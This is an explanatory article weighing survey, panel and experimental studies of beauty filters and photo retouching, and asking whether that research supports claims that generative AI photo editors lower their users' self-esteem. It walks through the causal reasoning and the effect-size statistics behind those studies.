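# Do beauty-filter studies show that AI photo editors harm the people who use them on themselves?

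## Beauty filters, AI photo editors and the measurement of self-esteem

A beauty filter is a preset effect that makes a face or body look closer to a beauty ideal, in a photo or in live video. Snapchat brought live face effects to a mass audience in 2015, and Instagram and TikTok followed. Psychologists have since run surveys and experiments on people who alter pictures of themselves, and many link the habit to lower self-esteem and more unhappiness with one's looks. That research focused on filters and selfie-editing apps. Large technology companies now also offer generative image editors, which use AI to redraw a photo from a written instruction. Critics cite the older research as evidence that these newer tools harm people who use them on their own pictures. Whether it supports that claim depends on how similar the tools are and on what exactly the psychologists measured.

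### How the tools change a picture

Retouching means changing a photo by hand after taking it. In a selfie-editing app, the user picks a tool and drags a slider or a fingertip until the result looks right. *OpenFilter* (Riccio, Psomas and colleagues, 2022) lists the edits made to one set of faces that researchers had beautified with apps such as BeautyPlus and Fotor: smoothing the skin and enhancing its tone, removing acne, slimming the face, recolouring eyes and lips, and reshaping the jaw and forehead. The user decides on each edit and can usually switch back to the original to compare. Many apps also offer one-tap presets, which count as beauty filters here.

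An augmented reality (AR) filter works live, while the user looks at the screen. Software finds the face in the camera frame and places landmarks on it, which are points that mark the corners of the eyes, the edge of the lips and the line of the jaw. *Localize, Don't Beautify* (Ilyosbekov, 2026), a study of cosmetic-surgery previews, used a mesh of 478 landmarks. A beauty filter shifts some of the landmarks by a fixed rule, for example by drawing those around the nose together and pushing those around the eyes apart. The pixels in between stretch or shrink to match, which changes the shape of the face. The filter also blurs fine skin texture while leaving the eyes and brows sharp, and many filters add make-up. The software repeats all this for every frame, so the altered face moves with the real one.

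A beauty filter applies the same rule to every face. The person using it chooses the filter, and sometimes its strength, but not the ideal it applies. Riccio and colleagues applied eight popular beauty filters, all designed by Instagram users, to a collection of 108,501 faces by running Instagram on an emulated phone and feeding it the photographs through a virtual webcam. They note that beauty filters of this type tend to make similar changes, giving faces smooth and evenly coloured skin, almond-shaped eyes, full lips, a small nose and prominent cheeks.

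Users of a generative image editor upload a photo and type the changes they want. According to Google's developer documentation, *Nano Banana image generation*, a text prompt can add, remove or modify elements of an image, change its style or adjust its colours. Google upgraded the editor in its Gemini app in August 2025. In *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade*, Sharon and Brichtova (2025) presented likeness as the main gain, writing that people notice when a picture of themselves is "close but not quite the same". Google's *Nano Banana 2.1*, the product page for the current version, lists makeovers and hairstyle trials among the suggested uses. Google says users can also type a request in Google Photos to remove someone's sunglasses or fix a missed smile.

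Many AI photo edits have nothing to do with beauty. A person can ask for a smaller nose, but also for a new background or a beehive haircut. A generative editor beautifies users only when they ask for it or the model does it unasked.

An AI photo editor may make changes the user did not request because it generates a whole new picture. The model turns the photo and the instruction into numerical codes and uses both to produce the new image, including the parts of the face that the user never mentioned. Ilyosbekov tested five current configurations, from OpenAI, Google, ByteDance and Black Forest Labs, on synthetic faces. In one example, a request to tighten the jaw and neck also smoothed the forehead and the skin around the eyes. The test shows that edits spread, but with fifteen faces in the main analysis and one output per request, it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would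 meet this. Wording is part of the cause. *Editing on the Generative Manifold* (2026), a study of trade-offs in image editing, traces such spillover to text instructions that do not specify where to make a change or how far to take it.

The companies' own instructions reflect this. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises users to write "change only X", list what must stay the same, and check the result for other changes. To keep part of an image identical to the pixel, a user has to paste the approved edit back into the original. Marking the area to be edited is not enough. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, the preceding version of the model treats such a mask as guidance and may not follow its exact shape. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) says that consistency between the input and output character "is not always perfect". *Persistent Identity Preservation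 in Generative Image Models* (2026) finds that, with most of the methods it compares, small unrequested changes add up when a user edits an already edited picture. These changes can also tend in one direction. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that three open-weight editors lightened skin in 62 to 71% of the portraits they returned, as scored by two AI models, though no prompt asked for it.

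Psychologists have barely begun to study these editors as a separate kind of tool. In *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, Soman, Mishra and Chakladar (2026) reviewed research from 2021 to 2026 on technologies that show users an altered version of themselves. They sorted the technologies into beauty filters for still photos, AR filters for live video, avatars made from a body scan, and cartoon-like avatars such as Memoji. The list does not include editors that take written instructions. Their search returned 624 records, including duplicates, and eight studies met their criteria. So for now, the case against generative editors has to rely largely on analogy with filters.

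### What the studies measure

Self-esteem is a person's view of their own worth. Trait self-esteem is that view over months and years, while state self-esteem is that view at a given moment and can change within an afternoon. Appearance self-esteem is how a person values themselves with regard to their looks. Body dissatisfaction, unhappiness with one's own body or face, is related to low self-esteem but distinct from it. Self-objectification means judging oneself mainly by how one looks to others. Researchers measure all of these with questionnaires, and the wording of the items shows how different the concepts are.

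| Outcome | A standard scale | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Trait self-esteem | Rosenberg's Self-Esteem Scale of 1965, ten items | "On the whole, I am satisfied with myself." |
| State self-esteem | Heatherton and Polivy's State Self-Esteem Scale of 1991, twenty items on performance, social standing and appearance | "I feel confident about my abilities." |
| Appearance self-esteem | The six appearance items of the State Self-Esteem Scale | "I am pleased with my appearance right now." |
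| Body dissatisfaction | The body dissatisfaction items of the Eating Disorder Inventory of 1983 | "I think that my stomach is too big." |
| Self-objectification | The body surveillance items of McKinley and Hyde's 1996 scale of objectified body consciousness | "During the day, I think about how I look many times." |

None of the ten items on Rosenberg's self-esteem scale mentions looks, so someone can dislike their nose more after an hour with a filter and still agree that on the whole they are satisfied with themselves. How much the first feeling affects the second depends on how much of their self-worth they base on appearance, which varies widely between people. Self-objectification is even less closely tied to self-esteem than body dissatisfaction is. A person who thinks about their looks all day may like what they see, so a higher body surveillance score need not come with lower satisfaction.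 The choice of item also matters when measuring body dissatisfaction, because there is no obvious reason why a filter that reshapes the face would change someone's answer about their stomach.

A researcher who reports only the appearance items of the State Self-Esteem Scale under the heading of state self-esteem has found something narrower than the heading suggests. The scale has 20 items, each rated from 1 to 5, so the total runs from 20 to 100. Suppose a filter lowers each of the six appearance answers by half a point and leaves the other fourteen unchanged. The appearance score and the total both fall by 3 points, but this is a much larger share of the appearance score's 24-point range than of the total's 80-point range.

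Soman and colleagues separate the constructs for similar reasons. They class self-esteem as a general psychological resource, alongside resilience and self-compassion, and group body-image measures separately. They note that body appreciation has only a moderate negative correlation with body dissatisfaction, so the two are not simply opposites. They also observe that much of this literature measures self-esteem beforehand, often to see whether people with low self-esteem react more strongly, rather than as an outcome. Such a study may have "self-esteem" in its title without testing whether filters lower it.

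### What each type of study can show

A cross-sectional study is a survey that measures everything once. It can show that people who retouch more also report lower self-esteem, how strong the association is, and whether it survives adjustment for age, gender or hours on social media, but not which came first. Retouching may lower self-esteem, people with low self-esteem may retouch more, or something else, such as teasing at school or perfectionism, may cause both. Many such studies also fit a model in which retouching leads people to compare themselves with the edited picture, and the comparison lowers their self-esteem. A model with the order reversed would fit about as well, so a good fit is weak evidence for the order of events.

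A panel study measures the same people several times, and this gives some grip on order. In the simplest version the researchers predict self-esteem at the second survey from two things measured at the first:

self-esteem₂ = a × self-esteem₁ + b × retouching₁ + error

If b is negative, people who retouched more at the start later had lower self-esteem than their earlier score would have predicted. Running the same equation with the roles exchanged tests whether low self-esteem leads to later retouching. Better models also separate lasting differences between people from changes within one person, because only the within-person part shows what happens when someone retouches more than usual. A panel study cannot rule out a third factor that changes between surveys, such as a break-up that leads a person to retouch more and also lowers their self-esteem. The gap between surveys also matters,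 because researchers who return after six months will miss an effect that fades in a day.

A randomised experiment is the strongest design for showing cause. Chance decides who gets the filter, so the groups are similar on average in everything else, including their self-esteem beforehand. Any difference afterwards is due to the treatment or to chance, and statistics can quantify how likely chance is to produce such a difference. The experiments in this field are limited mainly in scope. Participants typically see an altered face for a few minutes, in a setting they did not choose, and answer questions straight away. The results also depend heavily on what the comparison group did. Looking at one's unaltered selfie may itself lower mood, so a filter that appears harmless against that baseline might look harmful against a group that saw no picture of themselves. Participants who guess the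 purpose may also give the answers they think the researcher expects.

Results from these designs come in different units. A correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation in one measure that goes along with the other. An r of −0.20 between retouching and self-esteem therefore leaves 96% of the variation in self-esteem unaccounted for. As a rough convention, the statistician Jacob Cohen called a correlation of 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

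A standardised coefficient, usually written β, comes from an equation with several predictors. It is the expected difference in the outcome, in standard deviations, when one predictor differs by one standard deviation and the others are held constant. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If scores on Rosenberg's scale, which run from 0 to 30, have a standard deviation of 5 points, a β of −0.20 means that someone one standard deviation above the average in retouching scores about one point lower than an otherwise similar person at the average. Coefficients from panel studies are generally smaller because the earlier score already explains most of the later one, so Cohen's convention for correlations sets too high a standard for them.

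Experimenters mostly report a standardised mean difference, or d, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Cohen called 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If one person is picked at random from the filter group and one from the comparison group, the filter user will have the lower score half the time when the filter has no effect. If filters lower scores and the scores are bell-shaped, that figure is about 56% at a d of 0.2, 64% at 0.5 and 71% at 0.8. When the same people answer before and after, some researchers instead divide by the standard deviation of the individual changes, which can make the same shift in points look considerably larger. Neither d nor r measures how long an effect lasts.

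### The argument in six premises

The step from filter studies to the claim that generative editors harm the people who use them on themselves can be set out as follows:

1. People who alter their pictures more feel worse about themselves.
2. Altering the picture is a cause of this.
3. It works through seeing an improved version of oneself.
4. Generative editors produce such a version at least as convincingly.
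5. The user's choice of the edit does not remove the effect.
6. The effect is large or lasting enough to count as harm.

Surveys can settle premise 1, but premise 1 gives the conclusion little support unless premise 2 is also true. If people edit more because they already dislike their looks, a new editor would attract them without making them feel any worse. Premise 2 could be true even if premise 1 is false, because an experiment can detect an effect that is hidden in a survey by other differences between people. The argument includes premise 1 because most of the evidence is about it.

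Premise 3 links beauty filters to AI photo editors. A landmark filter and a model that redraws a photo work very differently, but they may have the same result, a better-looking picture of the user. If filters do harm in some other way, such as through the time users spend inspecting their faces for flaws, then a convincing picture would matter less, and an editor that returns one in a single step might even be less harmful. Premise 4 requires more than realism, because a realistic picture of the user in a raincoat need not make them look better. It also depends on how people actually use these editors and what the models add unprompted.

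Premise 5 is needed because people who use a generative editor write the request themselves, whereas participants in an experiment usually see an alteration that someone else chose. An experiment that let people use a generative editor on their own photos and measured their self-esteem against a suitable comparison group would make premises 4 and 5 unnecessary, at least for the edits it covered. Premise 6 would still be needed, because it is partly a judgement of value and because a test on the day would give the same d of 0.2 whether the effect faded within hours or lasted a year.

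## Surveys linking photo editing to lower self-esteem, and which comes first

Surveys support premise 1, that people who edit their photos more feel worse about themselves, mainly when "worse" means unhappier with their looks. The link with overall self-esteem seems much weaker, and is close to zero in a German survey that used Rosenberg's scale. Which comes first is harder to establish. The strongest survey evidence, from a panel of Chinese women, suggests that editing has an effect, but on body satisfaction rather than self-esteem.

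### How strong the association is

Ozimek, Lainas and colleagues (2023), in *How photo editing in social media shapes self-perceived attractiveness and self-esteem*, surveyed 403 adults with Instagram accounts. They posted the questionnaire on social media and let it spread from there, which brought in mostly students (87%) and mostly women (78%), with an average age of 27.6. Participants answered five questions about how often they used beautifying filters or edited their face or figure with apps such as Facetune. The average answer was 1.89 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), so the sample contained few heavy editors.

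People who edited more felt slightly less attractive (r = −0.15). They also scored higher on self-objectification (0.22) and compared their looks with other people's more often (0.24). Editing shared between 2% and 6% of its variation with each of these measures. Self-esteem correlated much more strongly with feeling attractive (0.60) than editing did.

The researchers then fitted a mediation model, which estimates how much of an association runs through intermediate steps. In their model, people who edit more objectify themselves more and make more comparisons, people who do those things feel less attractive, and people who feel less attractive have lower self-esteem. The strength of a path is the product of the coefficients along it, so a path can be very weak even when each link is moderate. For example, coefficients of 0.2, −0.4 and 0.5 multiply to −0.04.

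Ozimek and colleagues report an effect of −0.020 for all the indirect paths combined, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.038 to −0.006. If that is a standardised coefficient, as the β in front of it suggests, it equals a tenth of a point on a version of Rosenberg's self-esteem scale with a standard deviation of 5 points. The remaining direct association was 0.012, in the opposite direction and indistinguishable from zero, which brings the total to −0.008. The paper's conclusion that editing is negatively related to self-esteem therefore holds for the indirect paths, but the model as a whole implies almost no difference in self-esteem between people who edit more and those who edit less.

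The comparison questions were about other people's looks, not edited pictures of oneself, so the survey does not test the premise that the effect works through seeing an improved version of oneself (premise 3).

*AI Beauty Filters, and Appearance Self-Esteem* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger coefficient from India. It covers two cross-sectional surveys, one of 468 people who used AI beauty filters on various social media platforms and one of 312 users of a single app, BeautyPlus Cam–AI Photo Editor. According to a review by Soman and colleagues, filter use predicted low appearance self-esteem (β = 0.252), fear of having one's looks judged badly (β = 0.388), and a poorer momentary body image (β = 0.650). The coefficients are positive because higher scores on these outcomes mean feeling worse. The associations with negative emotional outcomes were stronger in the single-app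 survey.

This is the clearest support for premise 1 in any of the recent surveys, but only for appearance self-esteem. Everyone in the samples already used filters, so the figures only compare heavier users with lighter ones. The researchers also chose participants because they fitted the topic, so the samples may not resemble filter users in general. In the same model, the wish to match an ideal self predicted filter use (β = 0.538). That would also fit the reverse explanation, that people who are unhappy with their looks seek out filters.

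Soman and colleagues class the tools as beauty filters. Despite the "AI" in the app's name, this is not a study of generative image editors, and the surveys did not cover edits that users request in writing.

### When the association disappears

Bugeja, Spirou and Raman (2026), in *The effects of social media and photo-editing applications on body image*, asked 169 Australian women aged 18 to 35 how often they used editing apps on the selfies they posted; 68 said never, 58 not often and 43 often. The women also rated their appearance on seven items, such as "I like the way I look without my clothes on", and filled in Rosenberg's self-esteem scale. Before the researchers controlled for self-esteem, editing frequency accounted for about 4% of the variation in satisfaction with appearance (p = 0.044). After they controlled for it, the figure fell to 1%, which chance could easily produce (p =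 0.525).

The drop is smaller than it sounds, from a weak association to a negligible one. The researchers had set their threshold for significance at 0.02 because they were testing several outcomes at once, and the unadjusted result didn't meet it either. Fear of having one's appearance judged was still associated with editing after the adjustment. On a scale from 6 to 30, women who often edited scored 20.7 and women who never did scored 17.9.

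The link between editing and women's satisfaction with their looks could disappear after adjusting for self-esteem for two reasons. Low self-esteem may come first, leading women to edit more and to like their looks less. Editing would then have no effect of its own, and the adjustment would rightly remove a misleading association. Or editing may come first, lowering women's self-esteem and through it their satisfaction with their looks. The adjustment would then remove the effect the researchers were looking for, much as a study of smoking and early death would find little if it compared only people with equally damaged lungs.

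These explanations have opposite implications for the claim that editing harms self-esteem, and further analysis of a single survey cannot decide between them. Under either explanation, the adjustment could shrink the difference only if the women who edited more also had lower self-esteem. The study therefore gives some support to premise 1, but it is not evidence for or against premise 2, that altering the picture is a cause.

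Bugeja and colleagues suggest that high self-esteem may protect women against the effects of editing. To test this, they would have had to check whether the link between editing and dissatisfaction is weaker among women with high self-esteem than among those with low self-esteem. They instead added self-esteem to the model as a control, which does not show whether the link differs between the two groups.

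There is also a problem of overlap. Self-esteem and satisfaction with appearance correlated at 0.72 in this sample, so they share just over half their variation, and adjusting for one leaves much less of the other to explain. (The published table gives this correlation a minus sign, and has self-esteem rising with fear of being judged, so the self-esteem scores there seem to run backwards. The adjustment works equally well in either direction.)

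### How an association can arise without an effect

A third factor that influences both editing and self-esteem, known as a confounder, can by itself produce a correlation of the size that studies in this field treat as meaningful. Suppose that concern about one's looks correlates 0.45 with editing and −0.45 with self-esteem, and that editing has no effect on self-esteem at all. With every variable expressed in standard deviations from its average:

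editing = 0.45 × concern + other causes

self-esteem = −0.45 × concern + other causes

If the other causes of editing have nothing to do with the other causes of self-esteem, concern is the only thing the two have in common. Their correlation is then the product of the two coefficients:

0.45 × (−0.45) ≈ −0.20

A survey of such people would show that heavier editors have lower self-esteem, and with a few hundred participants the result would probably be statistically significant. But their self-esteem wouldn't change if they all deleted their editing apps.

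The assumed values are realistic. In *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.46 between appearance anxiety and the use of beauty filters. In the Australian survey, the correlation between self-esteem and fear of having one's appearance judged had a magnitude of 0.66.

Researchers can measure concern about looks and adjust for it, but this would remove the example's correlation of −0.20 entirely only if the measure were perfect, which questionnaires are not. If only 70% of the variation in the concern scores reflects real differences in concern, adjustment leaves a correlation of about −0.07, even though editing has no effect in the example. In a large enough survey, that remainder would be statistically significant, and readers might attribute it to editing because it remained after the adjustment.

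A simpler possibility is reverse causation, in which low self-esteem leads people to edit their photos. Ma and colleagues cite a survey of 2,657 people that put self-esteem first. People with lower self-esteem were more afraid of being judged, and those who were more afraid used filters more. Ozimek and colleagues put editing first, but they grant that a significant mediation result shows only that the data fit their model. They leave open whether editing makes people objectify themselves or self-objectification leads them to edit.

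Surveys can do more to test whether the link arises because heavy social media users do more of everything and also feel worse. Soman and colleagues describe a survey by Caravelli, Henriksen and Blashill (2025), who asked 340 undergraduates at San Diego State University about two kinds of TikTok filter, those that improve the face and "goofy" ones meant to entertain. Taken separately, use of each kind was associated with more concern about one's body and more dissatisfaction with one's face. When the researchers entered both into the same analysis, only the use of appearance-improving filters still predicted these outcomes. Playing with filters in general therefore does not explain the association. But students who worry about their looks have an obvious reason to choose appearance-improving filters, so this result does not show which came first either.

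### How a panel model separates change from lasting differences

Researchers usually analyse panel studies with a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each variable from earlier scores on both. The cross-lagged coefficients measure how well one variable predicts the other at a later time, for example how well editing in January predicts body satisfaction in July.

In its plain form the model can produce effects that do not exist. Suppose that half the variation in women's editing scores reflects lasting differences between them and half reflects passing fluctuation, and that the same goes for their satisfaction scores. Suppose too that the lasting parts correlate at −0.6 and that editing never affects satisfaction. Satisfaction in January then correlates 0.5 with satisfaction in July, and editing correlates −0.3 with satisfaction whichever months are compared. The cross-lagged coefficient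 from editing to satisfaction comes out as:

(−0.3 − 0.5 × (−0.3)) / (1 − 0.3²) ≈ −0.16

The reason is that one satisfaction score is only a rough guide to how satisfied a woman generally is. Her editing score adds some information about that, so it helps predict her later satisfaction without influencing it. The coefficient in the other direction is also −0.16, so a researcher might well conclude that editing and dissatisfaction each increase the other. Replication Index's *Why Most Cross-Lagged Models Are False* (2020), a post on a blog about psychology research methods, argues that the plain model created an artificial effect of this kind in research on self-esteem and depression.

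The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model deals with the problem by splitting each score into parts before it looks for any effect:

score = average of all participants at that survey + the person's lasting difference from the average + the person's deviation at that survey

The lasting difference is the "random intercept". Take a woman who rates her body satisfaction at 2.5, 2.6 and 2.1 in three surveys, when the average participant gives 3.0 each time. Her usual level is about 2.4, which is 0.6 below the average. Her deviations from her own usual level are +0.1, +0.2 and −0.3. Suppose her editing scores are 3.0, 3.5 and 3.1, so that she deviates from her usual 3.2 by −0.2, +0.3 and −0.1. (The software estimates the lasting part from correlations across the whole sample instead of averaging each woman's answers, but the idea is the same.)

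The model lets the lasting parts of editing and satisfaction correlate freely, and the researchers draw no conclusion from that correlation. If some women have always worried about their looks, and so always edit more and feel less satisfied, the correlation absorbs the difference between them and other women. This controls for the confounder in the earlier example, provided that the worry stays constant throughout the study.

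The cross-lagged equations then use only the deviations:

satisfaction deviation at the next survey = a × satisfaction deviation now + b × editing deviation now + error

editing deviation at the next survey = c × editing deviation now + d × satisfaction deviation now + error

A negative b means that after a woman edits more than she usually does, her satisfaction tends to be lower than usual. The woman in the example fits this pattern, since she edited more than usual at the second survey and was less satisfied than usual at the third. A negative d means that women edit more after being less satisfied than usual. Both estimates compare each woman with herself, so they aren't affected by the many other ways in which the women who edit most differ from the rest.

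The method needs at least three surveys. With two surveys of two variables, the model has thirteen unknowns to estimate from only ten variances and covariances. A third survey raises the number of variances and covariances to twenty-one, and the model's basic form then has twenty unknowns. That leaves only one to spare, so a good fit in a basic three-survey model is weak evidence that its assumptions are right.

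### Body satisfaction over a year

Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Editing selfies, eroding satisfaction*, applied this model to 1,160 Chinese women aged 16 to 43, who answered three surveys six months apart. They measured how often and how extensively the women edited photos. When a woman edited more than she usually did, she tended to report lower body satisfaction than usual six months later. This held for both measures and both six-month intervals, with coefficients ranging from −0.25 to −0.45.

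The evidence that dissatisfaction leads to later editing is less consistent. Between the first and second surveys, satisfaction did not predict later editing (−0.04 for frequency and 0.07 for extent, neither distinguishable from zero). Between the second and third, lower satisfaction predicted more editing, with coefficients from −0.15 to −0.21. The researchers infer a cycle in which editing and dissatisfaction reinforce each other. Their results more firmly support the effect of editing on satisfaction, which appears in both intervals and with larger coefficients. But the first interval does not rule out an effect of satisfaction on editing. The coefficient of −0.04 has a p-value of 0.415, which implies a standard error of about 0.05, so the true effect could be as strong as −0.14.

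Even an effect of −0.14 would be large by the standards of panel research. *Effect size guidelines for cross-lagged effects* (Orth, Bühler and colleagues, 2022) proposes 0.03 as a small effect, 0.07 as medium and 0.12 as large, in place of Cohen's higher figures for correlations. In its sample of published studies, three quarters of the effects from random-intercept models were no larger than about 0.11. The weakest effect of editing that Feng and colleagues report is twice the 0.12 benchmark, and the strongest is nearly four times as large as the benchmark.

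Effects so far above the usual range should be replicated before anyone relies on their size. The units may partly explain why they are so large. In this kind of model, a standard deviation normally refers to how much women vary around their own usual level, which is less than how much they differ from one another. If half the variation in body satisfaction is lasting, a coefficient of −0.25 corresponds to about −0.18 on the ordinary scale, and −0.45 to about −0.32. These are still substantial effects for a change in behaviour six months earlier.

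The model still cannot rule out a third factor that changes between surveys. If a woman starts following influencers with perfect skin, she might edit her selfies more right away while her satisfaction falls gradually over the following months, and in the model the later fall would look like an effect of the editing. Feng and colleagues also measured how much the women compared their looks with others' on social media, which may capture part of this, but other changes in the women's lives over the year would have gone unmeasured.

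The six-month gap makes it hard to tell how quickly the effect appears. A woman who edits more in January than she used to will often still be doing so in June, so the lower satisfaction she reports in July could be a response to selfies she edited the week before. The study cannot show whether the effect takes months to build up or appears within days and lasts only as long as the habit does. The women also reported everything themselves, and a woman in low spirits may judge both her body and her editing habits more harshly.

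The main limitation is that Feng and colleagues measured body satisfaction rather than self-esteem. The German survey's correlation of 0.60 between feeling attractive and self-esteem gives a rough idea of what their result could mean for self-esteem. If that correlation existed entirely because feeling attractive raises self-esteem, effects of −0.25 to −0.45 on satisfaction would become −0.15 to −0.27 on self-esteem. The real effect is likely to be smaller, because people with high self-esteem probably also judge their looks more kindly, and because some people care little about their appearance. None of these studies measured it. Still, this panel is the best survey evidence for premise 2, and it makes it hard to maintain that the link exists only because unhappy women edit more.

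### Appearance anxiety and filter use

Ma and colleagues studied beauty filters specifically, but their design is weaker. They surveyed 339 Chinese women aged 18 to 35 twice, six months apart, and measured appearance anxiety, the worry that others will judge one's looks unfavourably. They also asked the women about using filters when posting, searching for beauty information and seeking feedback on their looks. For each behaviour, they fitted a plain cross-lagged model adjusted for age, education and body mass index.

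| Behaviour | Effect of earlier anxiety on later behaviour (β) | Effect of earlier behaviour on later anxiety (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Using beauty filters | 0.280 | 0.446 |
| Searching for beauty information | 0.394 | 0.377 |
| Seeking feedback on one's looks | 0.305 | 0.499 |

The coefficients suggest that anxious women turn to filters and that filters make women more anxious, with the second effect stronger. However, they mix change within women with lasting differences between them, because two surveys are too few for the random-intercept model that would separate the two. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this. As a check, they reran the models assuming that 25%, 40% or 55% of the variation was lasting, and the coefficients stayed positive and significant each time. The check also assumed that the lasting parts of anxiety and filter use correlate no more strongly than the scores themselves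 do, at 0.46. If women who are habitually anxious about their looks are also very often habitual filter users, that correlation would be higher and the estimated effect of filters would be smaller.

The table's other rows are a further reason for caution. Looking up skincare advice does not change anyone's picture, yet it predicted later anxiety almost as well as filter use did, and the two coefficients' confidence intervals overlap. Beauty content may itself raise anxiety, or all three behaviours may be signs of the same preoccupation with looks, which drives later anxiety. The researchers modelled each behaviour separately, so it is unclear how much filter use would add to the prediction once the others were taken into account. They also did not adjust for self-esteem, depression or perfectionism.

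Filter use at the first survey correlated more strongly with anxiety six months later (0.57) than with anxiety at the time (0.46), which is odd because associations normally weaken with time. Anxiety at the first survey was a weaker predictor of later anxiety (0.47) than filter use was. Harm that builds up slowly could produce this pattern, but a single sample of 339 women is not enough to tell a real delay from a quirk of the data. The study's results match those of Feng and colleagues on the direction of the effect but add little to their evidence for it.

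### How much research there is

In October 2026 Soman and colleagues published the systematic review that found only eight eligible studies. The number is small partly because their search terms required a mention of AI, AR filters, avatars or a similar technology together with an idea such as the ideal self, which left out most surveys of ordinary retouching. They read 61 reports in full and excluded 53. The most common reason, which applied to 24 reports, was that the technology did not use AI or AR to represent the user's own appearance. The review covered publications up to May 2026, a month before the issue of *Body Image* that carries the three-wave Chinese panel. None of the eight studies followed people over months, so the review offers no evidence of its own on whether photo editing or lower self-esteem comes first outside the laboratory.

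Sampling was the most common weakness. The reviewers rated each study against a standard checklist. They could not confirm for any of the surveys that the sample represented its target population, or rule out that people who responded differed from those who did not. The samples came mainly from India, the United States and the United Kingdom, and researchers mostly recruited people who were easy to reach or fitted the topic. These problems cast more doubt on the size of the association than on whether it exists. A survey that mainly attracts people with strong feelings about filters could show a much stronger or weaker link than a random sample of users would.

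Of the eight studies, four are about AR filters, two are about beauty filters for still photos, one is about body-scan avatars and one is about Memoji. Only the Memoji study, which had 32 participants, measured general self-esteem as an outcome. Participants had higher self-esteem when they appeared on video calls as their Memoji avatar than when they appeared on ordinary video.

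## Experiments in which people see their own face altered

The experiments give only weak support for premise 2, that altering the picture is a cause of feeling worse. They should test it better than the Chinese panel, which could not rule out that something else in the women's lives had changed along with their editing, because an experiment randomly assigns who sees an altered face. But their results conflict, and most did not measure self-esteem. In the largest experiment that did, a beauty filter briefly raised appearance self-esteem.

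### A slimming filter on one's own face

Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz (2025), in *Digitally curated beauty*, proposed that people who see a filtered picture of themselves compare their real appearance with it, much as they might compare themselves with a model. They called this social self-comparison. If they are right, seeing a filter on one's own face should do more harm than seeing the same filter on someone else's.

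Researchers recruited 187 American adults online, aged 19 to 66, including 156 women, and split them into three groups. According to *Beauty filtered selfies are more damaging than filtered photos of others* (Reynolds, 2025), one group put a face-slimming filter on themselves, another watched a video of someone else using it, and the third put on a neutral filter that only changed the colours. *Social self-comparison* (Dolan, 2025), a news report on the study, describes the neutral filter as a blue tint. Everyone then answered questions about their body, their wish to lose weight and their attitudes to fat people. The researchers did not measure self-esteem.

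Soman and colleagues report two direct effects, meaning differences between the groups themselves. People who used the slimming filter made the strongest comparisons, and they had a greater preference for the filtered picture over their real appearance. The other effects appeared only through a mediator. Comparison carried an effect on self-objectification, the wish to lose weight and anti-fat attitudes. "Body dysmorphic cognitions", such as the thought that one would be much happier if one looked different, carried an effect on all of these and on the gap between a person's actual and ideal body, mainly when the slimming filter was set against the blue tint. (Body dysmorphic disorder is a psychiatric condition of distressing preoccupation with flaws that others barely notice. Agreeing with such statements after trying a filter is a much milder thing.)

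Dolan describes several of these indirect effects as plain differences between the groups, but indirect effects are weaker evidence. Participants were randomly assigned to use the filter but not to have dysmorphic thoughts, and people who have many of these thoughts probably wanted to lose weight before they opened the app. Suppose the filter raises dysmorphic thoughts by 0.4 standard deviations, and people who score one standard deviation higher on these thoughts score 0.5 standard deviations higher on the wish to lose weight. A mediation model will give an indirect effect of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, even if the second link exists only because the same people have always scored high on both, in which case the filter has not changed anyone's wish to lose weight.

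The direct effects are easier to interpret and less alarming. To prefer the filtered picture, people in the control group had to prefer a blue face to their own. Most people would more readily choose a slimmer picture, and they could do so without liking their real face any less. The result on comparison has a similar problem, because the two groups answered different questions. The people who filtered themselves reported how much they compared themselves with their own picture, and those who watched the video reported how much they compared themselves with the person in it.

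The group sizes were also oddly uneven, with 63 people in the slimming group, 79 in the video group and 45 in the blue-tint group. If each participant had an equal chance of landing in any group, a split this uneven would happen about 1% of the time. The researchers may have planned unequal groups, but they also excluded people who used a filter other than the one assigned. Participants assigned the blue tint might well have tried one of the app's many beauty filters instead. If the researchers excluded more such people from the blue-tint group, those who remained would have been less interested in their looks from the start. Soman and colleagues could not tell from the paper how the randomisation worked or whether the groups were alike beforehand, and they treat the study as an initial finding.

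### Taking, retouching and posting a selfie

Mills, Musto and colleagues (2018), in *"Selfie" harm*, randomly assigned 110 women at a Canadian university to one of three tasks. Thirty-seven took a single headshot and posted it to their own Facebook or Instagram profile. Another 37 could take several photos and retouch them in an app before posting one. The other 36 read an article about travel. Before and after the task, about ten minutes apart, the women marked on a line how strongly they had each of six feelings, and the researchers scored the marks from 0 to 100. Three of the six feelings changed differently between the groups.

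| Average change in feeling | Posted an untouched selfie | Could retouch the selfie first | Read an article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | +10.0 | +5.5 | −4.9 |
| Confident | −15.9 | −7.4 | −5.1 |
| Physically attractive | −6.5 | −6.0 | +1.9 |

Women who could retouch their photos felt less attractive afterwards than women who read the article (p = 0.02). The difference is 0.54 when divided by the spread of individual changes, and about 0.37 when divided by the spread of the women's starting scores. Taken alone, this result suggests that retouching makes women feel less attractive.

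But the effect of retouching is the difference between the two selfie groups, and they barely differed on attractiveness (p = 0.90). Confidence fell about half as far among women who could retouch, although this could be chance (p = 0.06). Mills and colleagues had expected retouching to help, but they found little evidence that it did and no evidence that it was worse than posting the photo unedited. Taking a selfie and posting it for friends to see seems to have caused the harm.

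The results do not rule out an effect of retouching either. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in attractiveness scores between the two selfie groups runs from about 7 points worse with retouching to about 8 points better. Posting a selfie lowered scores by only about 8 points compared with reading the article. Mills and colleagues also did not record what the women changed, so some of those who could retouch may have posted a photo they had hardly altered.

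Tiggemann and colleagues (2020), in *Uploading your best self*, randomly assigned 130 women aged 18 to 30 to look at Instagram pictures of either thin or average-sized women. All of them then took a selfie on a tablet and had ten minutes to edit it. Afterwards, both groups were in a worse mood and more dissatisfied with their faces. The more a woman had edited her selfie, the more her dissatisfaction grew.

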